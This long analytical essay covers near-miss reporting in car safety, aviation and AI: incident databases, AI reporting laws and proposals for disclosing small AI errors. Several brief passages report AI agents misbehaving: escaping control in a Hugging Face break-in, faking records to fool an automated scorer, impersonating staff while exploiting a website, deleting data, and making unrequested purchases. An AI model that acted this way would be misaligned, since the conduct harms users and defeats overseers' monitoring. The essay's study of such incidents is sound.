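The panel declined to investigate and recorded no reason. It asked the screener to keep watching for new cases, but he left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010 two employees read a crash investigation into another Cobalt whose airbags had failed. Neither reported its findings. One said that looking for new safety issues wasn't his job, and the other would have noted only problems with engines, power trains and speed control. In 2012 GM changed the format of its files, and NHTSA's software could no longer read them. Before the recall, staff looked at one of 13 later field reports that may have concerned the switch, and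 they didn't notice that the software had skipped the rest.

The auditors studied this defect because it had already killed people, so their account overrepresents failure. NHTSA does act on its records. It reports that it has influenced the recall of nearly nine million vehicles a year since 2000, and around 70 per cent of the investigations in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls.

But 70 per cent may also be too high. One official feared that investigations without a recall would damage the office's credibility with carmakers, and screeners learned not to propose investigations that might not lead to one. An office that wants early warnings has to accept that many of its investigations will find no defect.

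### What the FAA knew before the Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet approaching Reagan National airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, an FAA-charted path along the Potomac River. NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) calculated that a helicopter over the eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33, and even closer over the middle of the river.

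The table lists close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, mostly from figures that the NTSB obtained after the collision.

| Record | Period | Close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 |
| ASRS | 1988 – 2024 | 33 |
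| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 |
| Position data: less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 |
| Position data: less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 85 |

We can't add these figures together, because several people may have reported the same event. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine, since controllers at the airport often let helicopter pilots keep clear of jets by eye, but the 85 closest encounters are harder to explain as routine.

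The reports left out most of the close calls. Another set of position data shows that helicopters on two of the routes came within 500 feet of aeroplanes about 5.6 times a month, or 67 times a year. Airline pilots filed about 18 reports of close calls a year, so they reported at most about 27% of these encounters, and less if some of the reports concerned wider misses.

Still, 18 reports a year should have been enough. Some described this hazard, including evasive manoeuvres on the approach to runway 33 and helicopters flying too high. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported to ASRS that, on approach to another of the airport's runways, the aircraft had passed about 300 feet above what was probably a helicopter. The pilot asked for better separation from helicopters using the river.

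In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) gave Congress the board's analysis of why none of this led to action. An automated FAA system picked out 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 for staff to review, and the reviewers classed none of them as a near collision. They were mainly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter pilot who had permission to keep clear by eye might pass very close to a jet without breaking one. The reviewers also did not normally look up what pilots and controllers had reported.

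Frequent success had also made the arrangement seem safer than it was. Helicopters had avoided jets by eye so many times that controllers came to expect it, and Homendy writes that this made it harder for them to notice when something was going wrong. The tower's collision alarm was little help because controllers heard it so often. Researchers estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of such alarms at American control centres are false or unnecessary. In the half hour before the collision, an alarm sounded in the background of 18 of the controllers' radio messages.

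Some controllers in the tower had understood the danger for years. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in almost the same place in 2013, they formed a group to deal with helicopter traffic. The group proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and raised the idea again in later years. Senior managers did not adopt it and, members recalled, never explained why. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" are for hazards on the ground.

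Helicopter operators, meanwhile, mostly did not know how often their helicopters had set off a jet's collision warning system. When a helicopter gets too close, a warning to climb or descend sounds in the jet's cockpit. If the helicopter has no such system, its pilot may never find out. One operator did learn that its helicopters had been setting off these warnings, and it changed its procedures. Army pilots were less well informed, and three of them told investigators they had assumed the route's height limit kept them clear of the jets.

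The operator that changed its procedures is good evidence for the third premise, and the FAA's inaction is good evidence against it. The two cases are consistent if we consider who was able to use the information. The FAA had the records but did not see what they meant. The helicopter operators had a strong reason to avoid collisions, but nobody had told most of them about the close calls.

The FAA acted within weeks of the collision. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged it to close that stretch of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33, and three days later the FAA removed the stretch from its charts completely. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the route's position as part of the probable cause, along with the FAA's failure to review its data and to act on recommendations. The NTSB now wants the FAA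 to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell everyone involved when one occurs.

### What a record needs besides existing

To act on near misses, someone has to be able to group them by cause. NHTSA couldn't connect three reports about knees and keys because each had been filed under a different category. Software has made this grouping much easier. After the Washington collision, the FAA used an AI model to sort reports from controllers and pilots, which identified runway 33, crowded airspace and poor communication as recurring themes. But no model can recover a cause that is missing from the record, and refund records often omit the cause.

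Organisations also need analysts with enough time and knowledge to recognise unusual patterns in their records. Risk and Regulation's *the invisible work of risk management* describes how many airlines employ safety investigators whose main work is reading reports of minor incidents. Until shortly before its helicopter crashed, the Army brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on aviation. NHTSA had more staff, but Scovel's statisticians found that it had not consistently worked out what its data would look like if no defect existed, so it could not tell a real trend from chance.

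People who analyse a near miss well may still have no power to act on it. The tower controllers had correctly identified the cause and a remedy, but only more senior FAA managers could move the route. The manager who emailed Uber's leaders about its test cars had a similar problem. By contrast, NHTSA's defects office could open an investigation and inspect a carmaker's records, but it had never used its power to inspect, and it didn't understand what the switch did to the airbags.

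These requirements are a reason to send reports of AI errors to the developer and its other customers, as well as to a regulator. The reports should include enough detail for each recipient to look for the error.

Whoever receives a warning should have to answer it in writing, which takes little effort. In 2013 NHTSA's defects office turned down 32 of 56 proposals to investigate cars and recorded no justification for 18 of those refusals, so screeners could not learn from them or challenge them. If the FAA had been required to answer the controllers, a manager would have had to explain why 75 feet of separation was enough.

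## What AI incident databases and reporting laws leave out

Pilots report near misses to NASA partly because doing so can spare them a penalty, and carmakers send claims data to NHTSA because the law requires it. Firms rarely have a comparable reason to report small AI errors, so the public catalogues of AI failures depend mostly on journalists. The new laws on AI incidents cover only the most serious ones.

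### Where the databases get their cases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and most reports are news articles. Editors approve each report and match it to an incident by hand, according to Russo, Orlando and colleagues in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). They studied 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, an average of nearly five per incident.

Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The true total may be slightly lower, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. Atherton (2026) counts 148 new incidents between May and July in *AI Incident Roundup*. The incident numbers rose by another 210 in the next three and a half months.

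The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find its cases. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process.

1. A news service that reads more than 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same event. It passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. Two language models, a small one and then a larger one, sort these events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.
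3. The larger model's label stands only if most of the individual articles support it.
4. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the monitor already has the event.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI led to harm to people's health, their rights, property, communities, the environment or the running of critical infrastructure, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November.

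The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also accepts submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers sudden events, such as losses and crises, that do or might do harm. It also requires that the event "becomes public", so an error that a firm settles in secret does not count as one.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of harm and severity, and collects no cases of its own. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* gives a total of 1,600 incidents. Adding this figure to the database's would count the same events twice.

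The OECD's total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's, mainly because the OECD counts different things. The OECD's recent entries include a German official's forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, which it classed as a hazard. The AI Incident Database would exclude a forecast because nothing has happened yet.

The OECD's overview gives inconsistent rates, with around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD total was about 17,629 in mid-September and grew by roughly 23 a day over the following eight weeks. Some of that growth may be double counting, since the OECD warns that its software is likely to treat an article that appears more than four days after an event as a separate event.

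One entry can also cover many victims. Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. A chatbot error that overcharged 2,000 travellers might also count as one incident.

### Why a refunded error rarely gets in

Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database depends on journalism and so overrepresents events that grab attention or bear on current debates. A small error has to pass several filters to get in. Suppose one customer in 100 posts about a wrong charge, one post in 100 leads to a news story, and someone submits half of those stories. The database would then receive one error in 20,000. A fake video of a head of state would almost always get through.

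An error can still qualify for the AI Incident Database after the company compensates the customer. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, list a refund as one kind of response that editors can add to an incident. But they tell editors to leave out "ordinary friction", such as a customer's annoyance or a service that goes offline, unless it had consequences that mattered. An editor could reasonably treat a $40 overcharge repaid the same day as ordinary friction and leave it out.

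This weakens the second premise of the argument for disclosure, at least for public databases. When a firm refuses to pay a customer $40, the case usually doesn't make the news either. If refunds cut an error's chance of being entered from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000, they reduce the share of errors reported by 80 per cent, but nearly all of those errors would have gone unrecorded without refunds too. The need for publicity probably keeps out far more small errors than refunds do.

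Firms could fill the gap by contributing their own cases, and the database's founder, McGregor, expected some of them to. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that this hasn't happened as he hoped because a written record of harm can help someone sue. The detailed, honest accounts that are most useful to engineers are also the most useful to opposing lawyers. Many firms do collect complaints and bug reports, which can serve some of the same purposes without calling anything a harm. GM's manager had a similar motive for keeping the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers.

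The mixture of cases also makes trends hard to interpret. MIT found that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while tools for generating images, voices and video came to account for around half of all reported incidents. This proportion can fall even if AI systems make more mistakes. For example, if a database has 50 mistakes among 100 incidents one year and 90 among 300 a few years later, the proportion falls from 50 to 30 per cent.

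Comparing minor failures with serious ones also requires reliable severity ratings. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated 10 incidents for 10 kinds of harm. Their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final, joint ratings at least that well. The models can therefore rate severity about as consistently as people, whose own consistency is low. The comparison is rough because it covers only 10 incidents.

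### Which near misses count

The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, which it calls near harm. Reviewers classified 15 of 100 early incidents in the database as near misses and 41 as actual harm, with the other 44 unclear. The OECD would list a near miss as a hazard, and AIAAIC's definition includes potential harm. MIT's tracker includes any near misses that the AI Incident Database has accepted.

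Atherton and McGregor accept a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a nearby worker stops it by cutting the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

The rule keeps the database from filling up with cases where safeguards worked, but it excludes all such cases, including those that were precursors to larger failures. The database's editors would probably have rejected the OpenAI agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May, an early warning of the Hugging Face break-in, even if OpenAI had published it. They also normally exclude errors confined to testing.

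Incident databases do include some near misses that the potential victim noticed. In late October 2026, AI agents run by a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch's published account, which became Incident 1828, doesn't name the models or their developers because Epoch had not independently verified which ones were involved. So other firms using the same models can't tell from the account that they should check them.

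### Errors that no one complains about

Firms' internal records should be much fuller than the public databases, since an incident doesn't have to reach the news to be recorded. But those records also depend on somebody noticing the incident. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined how Microsoft detected problems in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which businesses use OpenAI's models.

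The researchers took incidents from Microsoft's internal system between June 2020 and February 2024, including only those that engineers had resolved or brought under control. They identified hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents by the name of the service or by words such as "GPT" in the title. For comparison, they collected an equal number of incidents from other cloud services over the same period.

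Engineers or customers reported 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. For the other services, they reported only 13.7 per cent. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher rate of false alarms, 11.0 per cent compared with 3.8 per cent.

Part of the difference may have been temporary, because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other software. Microsoft may well have better monitors now, and other companies' monitors may have been better or worse than Microsoft's at the time.

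This is partly because a monitor can count failed requests when a server stops responding, but the server records a success when a model gives a customer the wrong refund policy in good English. Chen and colleagues found that users often reported bad answers like this. Of the serious incidents they examined in detail, 14.5 per cent involved invalid output, and the rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments. The overall figure of 38.3 per cent therefore probably understates how much Microsoft relied on people to catch wrong answers, though the study gives no separate figure for them.

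The study can't show how many errors escaped both the monitors and the people, because its records contain only incidents that one or the other caught. Suppose people reported 38 of every 100 known incidents after the monitors had missed them. If people report half of what monitors miss, another 38 incidents remain unknown. If they report only one in ten, about 340 remain unknown. The unknown incidents would include errors that no one complains about, such as a small overcharge that the customer never spots.

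Companies may also be slow to fix small problems they have noticed. Microsoft took the longest to resolve low-severity incidents, because engineers often left them open for long periods.

Closing an incident does not always mean that its cause has been fixed. Code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of the serious incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6 per cent of them by changing code. To restore the service quickly, they often went back to an earlier version or improvised. A permanent repair may have followed, but a log that records only when the service recovered would not show it.

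### What the reporting laws require

Three laws require AI developers to report incidents to a public authority, whether or not the news covers them. The European Union's AI Act applies its main reporting rule, Article 73, to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with very large amounts of computing power.

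| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Largely postponed |
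| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Most of the triggers in this table come from Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version of New York's law would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the state later adopted California's definition.

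SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from August, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so the article has little to apply to for now. A separate part of the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025.

Federal law does not appear to have displaced either state law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. McGregor describes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June that would define the kinds of AI incident and create a way to report them to the federal government.

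Even when Article 73 applies in full, it will not cover most of the events in the public databases. An earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 35 per cent of reported incidents as high-risk under the AI Act and 3 per cent as involving prohibited uses. These figures are rough, because in MIT's later trial, four of the eight models tested agreed with the experts on this classification less than chance would predict until the researchers improved the instructions.

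The laws mostly classify events by how much harm they did, as the accident triangle does, so a regulator who relies on these reports will see few precursors that didn't do serious damage themselves.

California's law makes one exception, requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The exception might cover an agent that secretly altered its activity logs while doing routine work for its developer, but not one that lied to a customer about a refund, because the deceived party must be the developer.

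The Hugging Face break-in is hard to fit into this definition. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but SB 53 makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Some agents had faked records to fool an automated scorer, but it is debatable whether the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring. Even if it was, the deception would be reportable only if it materially increased catastrophic risk.

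California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law, so the public will not see them. The state plans to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but these may give the number of incidents without the causes, which other developers would need to know.

### Three events compared

The table applies each database's rules and each law to three events. In the first, a chatbot overcharges a customer by $40 and the firm refunds the money. In the second, an agent deletes a small company's live database and the hosting firm restores it two days later, similar to what happened to PocketOS. In the third, an agent is about to send a company's payroll to the wrong accounts when an employee cuts off its access. The entries for Article 73 and the RAISE Act show how each would apply if fully in force.

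| Database or law | Refunded chatbot error | Database deleted and restored | Agent stopped before doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Only if it becomes public and editors consider it more than ordinary friction | Yes, if public | Yes, if public; usually not if a built-in safeguard stopped the agent |
| OECD monitor | Only if it is in the news | Yes, if in the news | As a hazard, if in the news |
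| AIAAIC Repository | Only if it becomes public | Yes, if public | Probably, if public |
| MIT tracker | Only if the AI Incident Database has it | Only if the AI Incident Database has it | Only if the AI Incident Database has it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Very unlikely | No |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Only if the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | As in California |

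The deleted database is the most likely to be publicly recorded, as PocketOS's case shows. The OECD's monitor lists a similar but smaller case from November 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes. He recovered them, but the monitor still classed the deletion as an incident, on the grounds that the harm had already happened. This classification is consistent with treating a compensated error as a minor loss.

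Article 73 would probably not cover the deletion, even with the rule fully in force. A coding agent at a car rental software firm is unlikely to count as high-risk, and car rental is not critical infrastructure. If an agent deleted an electricity grid operator's database, an operator with good backups might have nothing to report, because the rule on infrastructure requires the disruption to be irreversible. The next operator to run the same agent might have no backups.

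The employee who stopped the payroll agent knows most of what another firm would need to know, including what the agent was about to do and which permissions allowed it. But the incident won't appear in any database unless somebody makes it public, and the company has little reason to disclose that its agent nearly misdirected everyone's wages.

When a firm refunds a customer $40 for an AI mistake, nobody outside the firm will normally record it. Even if the customer complains online and a journalist reports it, the databases will probably include the customer's account of the error but not its cause. The US order on driverless-car crashes is the clear exception, since it applies even when the company has paid for the damage.

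## What could be disclosed about small errors

A hypothetical AI agent places orders for an online shop's customers. When a confirmation is slow to arrive, the agent treats the order as failed and sends it again. In three months it charges 400 customers an extra $40 each, and the shop refunds the full $16,000. The fault is in the agent's software, which its developer also supplies to other businesses.

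These errors meet the test for a precursor. Another business might use the same agent to pay its suppliers or order a patient's medicine, and sending one of those instructions twice could ruin a small firm or cause an overdose. But the AI incident laws would not require the shop to report the errors, and they would probably never appear in the public databases. Five kinds of rule could change that, and each would inform different people.

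### Regular counts of errors and payments

The shop could send a regulator a summary every quarter, much as American carmakers do under the early warning rules. One line would give the cause, "order sent twice after a slow confirmation", along with the 400 errors, the $16,000 in refunds and the total number of orders. Other firms and the public would see that line only if the regulator published it.

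Banks already keep records of this kind. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, treats near misses as useful information for managing risk. Financial firms also compare their fraud losses with a normal level and raise the alarm when losses rise too far above it. This works only once firms have agreed on categories of loss and use them consistently. Gomez and colleagues want AI developers to do the same for widespread, low-level harm, and to report "an abnormal change in its rate, severity, or distribution".

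A rule based on abnormal changes would catch the shop's fault only if the fault was new. If the shop usually made 100 double charges a quarter, chance would rarely push the total above 130, so 400 would stand out. But if the agent had the fault from the day the shop installed it, 400 a quarter would be the normal level and nobody would raise an alarm. A regulator could still notice the fault by comparing the shop with others that use different agents, provided they all sort their errors the same way.

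Counts are also poor at revealing causes that nobody thought to list. If the form offers only "billing error", the double charges will disappear among mistyped prices and expired discounts, as reports about GM's ignition switch disappeared among NHTSA's categories. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, draw a similar lesson from reports of financial crime. Those that banks file whenever a transaction passes a threshold are easier to analyse, but written accounts catch more new problems. A quarterly return could include both counts and a short description of each of the firm's most common errors.

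### A duty to report once small errors add up

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. Incidents too small to matter individually can then count together as a large one. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have no working equivalent and treat each incident separately.

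DORA's thresholds would be too high for the shop, even if the law applied to it. Gomez and colleagues list several, including more than 100,000 clients or 10 per cent of users affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, and a financial impact above €100,000. The shop's fault lasted for months, but it affected only 400 customers and cost $16,000. At €40 each, the shop would have to pay more than 2,500 refunds to pass the financial threshold.

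A better threshold would depend on how much harm the fault could do at its worst. Suppose a fraction *q* of occurrences are serious and the firm reports the fault at occurrence number *N*. The chance of at least one serious failure by then is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. If one occurrence in 300 is serious, that chance is about 5 per cent at a threshold of 15, 28 per cent at 100 and 74 per cent at 400. If only one in 100,000 is serious, the firm can wait for about 5,000 occurrences and keep the chance to about 5 per cent.

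These figures assume that the firm knows about every error. If only one double charge in ten leads to a refund, 15 refunds represent about 150 errors, and the chance of a serious failure by then is 39 per cent. Nobody knows *q* in advance either. A regulator would have to set rough thresholds, low for agents that can move money or order medicine and much higher for chatbots that only answer questions.

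Firms could also avoid the threshold by describing causes narrowly. The shop might attribute 150 double charges to slow banks, 130 to a slow warehouse and 120 to slow internet connections, keeping each cause below a threshold of 200. An honest description would attribute all 400 to the agent treating a missing response as a failure.

The errors might also be spread across several firms. If ten shops had 40 refunds each and the threshold was 100, none of them would have to report. The developer is best placed to add up the refunds, but customers seldom complain to developers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent. So the rule would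 have to require shops to send their counts to the developer, and the developer to report the total.

Gomez and colleagues tested the idea of combining incidents on ten AI cases, including the period when users of xAI's Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised fake images an hour. They asked whether their own criteria would have led someone to escalate each case. They report that two cases escalated only because the criteria allowed many smaller harms to count together, as neither case reached the required severity in any single category of harm. The exercise makes a good case for adding incidents together but doesn't show that the criteria would work without a lot of judgement.

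### Confidential reports to a body that cannot punish

An engineer at the shop could instead write to a neutral body, as pilots write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The engineer would explain that the agent treats a slow confirmation as a failed order and describe how the shop found out. The body would remove the shop's name and warn the developer and other businesses that use the agent, who could test for the fault the same afternoon. The regulator and the public would see the anonymous description but might never learn how many customers had been overcharged.

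The weakness is that reporting is voluntary. NASA also runs a version of the aviation system for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part, and that some of those left because they thought it ineffective. If shops using AI joined at the same rate and ten of them had the double-charging fault, there would be about a 25 per cent chance that at least one belonged to the scheme. The number of members may understate the scheme's coverage, since a few large railways could carry much of the traffic. With AI, getting the developer to join would matter more than getting any one shop to join.

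Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their products can do harm in almost any industry. Some aviation schemes also depend on trade unions, which barely exist in AI companies.

A firm would probably want legal protection before it wrote such a report. Wei and Heim describe a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, because nobody was harmed. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to the shop, whose customers lost money until it refunded them. A reasonable compromise would stop lawyers from using the report but still let customers sue with their own bank statements as evidence.

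### Settlements that cannot bar telling a regulator

Wei and Heim list confidential settlements among the loopholes that weaken incident reporting, along with court orders that keep evidence secret. A law could bar firms from enforcing any settlement clause that stops a customer from telling a regulator about an error. The firm could still keep the settlement amount secret from other claimants.

This rule would cost firms almost nothing, but it would do little about the 400 refunds, because a customer who gets $40 back doesn't usually sign anything. Suppose the double charge emptied three customers' accounts, their rent payments failed, and the shop paid each of them $2,000 in return for silence. The rule would let those three speak to the regulator, but they would have little reason to, having already been paid, and the regulator would have no reason to ask them. Other shops and the public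 would not find out about the error.

The rule would be more useful for larger losses, where a customer has a lawyer who understands the fault. Even then, it lets people report but doesn't require them to, unlike the early warning rules for carmakers.

### Outside evaluators with access to a firm's records

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, access to its systems similar to an employee's. They work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). In June 2026 OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about the company's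 GPT-5.6 Sol model. Late that year, OpenAI also arranged standing access for outside evaluators.

These evaluators would probably never see the 400 refunds, which are in the shop's accounts. If the shop had complained to the developer, the evaluators could find the complaint, but six people studying the risks of advanced AI have little reason to read about double charges. They are much better placed to notice events like those that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator who saw the June alert about the agents taking over a shared service might have asked why the test was continuing.

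There is already some evidence that outsiders with access can correct a company's public account. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR read a less certain private version of that report. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public could learn of the difference because METR was allowed to describe it, though Brinsa complains that much of the evidence stayed hidden.

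SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. This is a fair objection to relying on evaluators alone, but a company that expelled them after an awkward finding would attract attention, which gives them some power even without legal authority.

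The table shows what people outside the shop would learn about the 400 refunds under each rule.

| Rule | The developer and other firms using the agent | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular counts | The cause, if the regulator publishes it | The number of errors, the cost and a category | Perhaps totals for the industry |
| Report once errors add up | A warning, if the regulator passes it on | The cause, once the errors reach the threshold | Perhaps a summary |
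| Confidential reports | How the fault works, if somebody reports it | An anonymous description | An anonymous description |
| No settlement may bar telling a regulator | Nothing | Whatever a customer chooses to say | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators at the developer | Anything the evaluators notice in the developer's own records | What the evaluators publish | What the evaluators publish, after redactions |

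### Where the published proposals disagree

Researchers have proposed several systems for reporting AI incidents, and they disagree most about what the law should make compulsory. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed the widest duty. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) called for a single national standard covering compulsory reports of some incidents, voluntary reports of others, and reports from the public. They did not specify which incidents had to be reported. By 2025, according to Sidhu and colleagues, they wanted reporting to be compulsory for all incidents and near misses, however minor.

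On that reading, the shop would have to report all 400 errors. But Dixon and Frase's 2024 paper leaves out the help-desk tickets and customer complaints that firms collect about their own products, and most of the evidence about refunds would be there.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They would start by requiring reports of a narrow set of severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reports, because broad rules could overwhelm agencies with trivial cases. A supporter of a federal database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would make a similar division, with voluntary reports for near misses and operational failures. The article mentions an AI agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check the price. Under either plan, the firms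 behind the egg purchase and the double charges would not have to report them.

Starting with severe events makes it harder to learn whether small errors predict them. Gailmard and colleagues expect regulators to revise the rules as evidence comes in, but voluntary reports would give regulators a patchy sample of small errors, and so little evidence for deciding whether to make those reports compulsory later.

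Wei and Heim are more concerned with who receives the reports. They argue that systems for learning from incidents should usually be separate from those for holding firms accountable, since people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Dixon and Frase hope that one framework can support both safety research and accountability. Wei and Heim's argument is strong for voluntary reports but matters less for compulsory ones, which a firm must file whether or not it trusts the agency.

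Sidhu and colleagues leave the dispute about scope open and focus on what a report should contain. In the first report, the firm would include only what it could reasonably know and mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Later reports would add the cause. This would suit the shop, which might notice a rise in refunds weeks before anyone worked out that slow confirmations were the cause.

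### Cost, privacy and secrets

If each report cost as much as a driverless-car crash report, reporting all 400 refunds separately would cost the shop about $101,000. A single report covering them all would cost about $253, plus the cost of finding the cause. Grouping also saves time for the people who read the reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 per cent of reported incidents did major harm and 82 per cent did none, so an agency that reviewed each incident separately would spend most of its time on harmless ones.

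Reporting can also become expensive when agencies don't coordinate. Wei and Heim count at least 45 requirements, some of them duplicates, to report cybersecurity incidents to 22 American federal agencies. An AI rule that ignored existing reports to banking, medical and transport regulators would create the same kind of duplication.

Reporting the number of errors poses little privacy risk, but investigating them can pose more. A regulator doesn't need the names of the 400 customers to learn that an agent sends orders twice. An engineer trying to reproduce the fault may need the logs, which could show what each customer bought. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names isn't always enough, because attackers can sometimes identify people from the remaining details. The shop could keep the logs itself, delete them after a fixed period, and give investigators only the ones they need.

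Firms also have secrets to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. But describing the shop's fault doesn't require revealing any secrets about how the developer trained its model. The most sensitive figure is probably the total number of orders, because rivals could learn from it how much the shop sells. The regulator could see that figure and publish only the error rate.

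The risk that disclosure will help attackers is harder to dismiss. Once fraudsters know that the agent repeats an order when the confirmation is slow, they could delay confirmations on purpose, receive two parcels and ask for a refund on one. Security researchers often tell the software's maker about a fault first and the public after a repair. But Wei and Heim note that developers can't always repair an AI model as cleanly as ordinary software, because its errors are probabilistic. A developer might reduce double orders from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and fraudsters could still exploit those that remain. Businesses that use the agent should therefore get the details early, and the public description can leave out how to trigger the fault.

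Published counts would also tempt people to compare firms unfairly. A shop that records every double charge could look worse than one that records only those the customer blames on AI, just as airlines that report carefully can appear to have more incidents. Clear definitions help, sometimes a lot. Some American states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies did not report these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite research that found consumers' complaints about data breaches fell 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

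A regulator can also check how complete the reports are by comparing several sources. Researchers who did this for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that 91 per cent were reported. For the shop, the regulator could compare its count with the card companies' records of disputes. Until someone has done this, it would be better to use the counts to look for faults than to rank firms.

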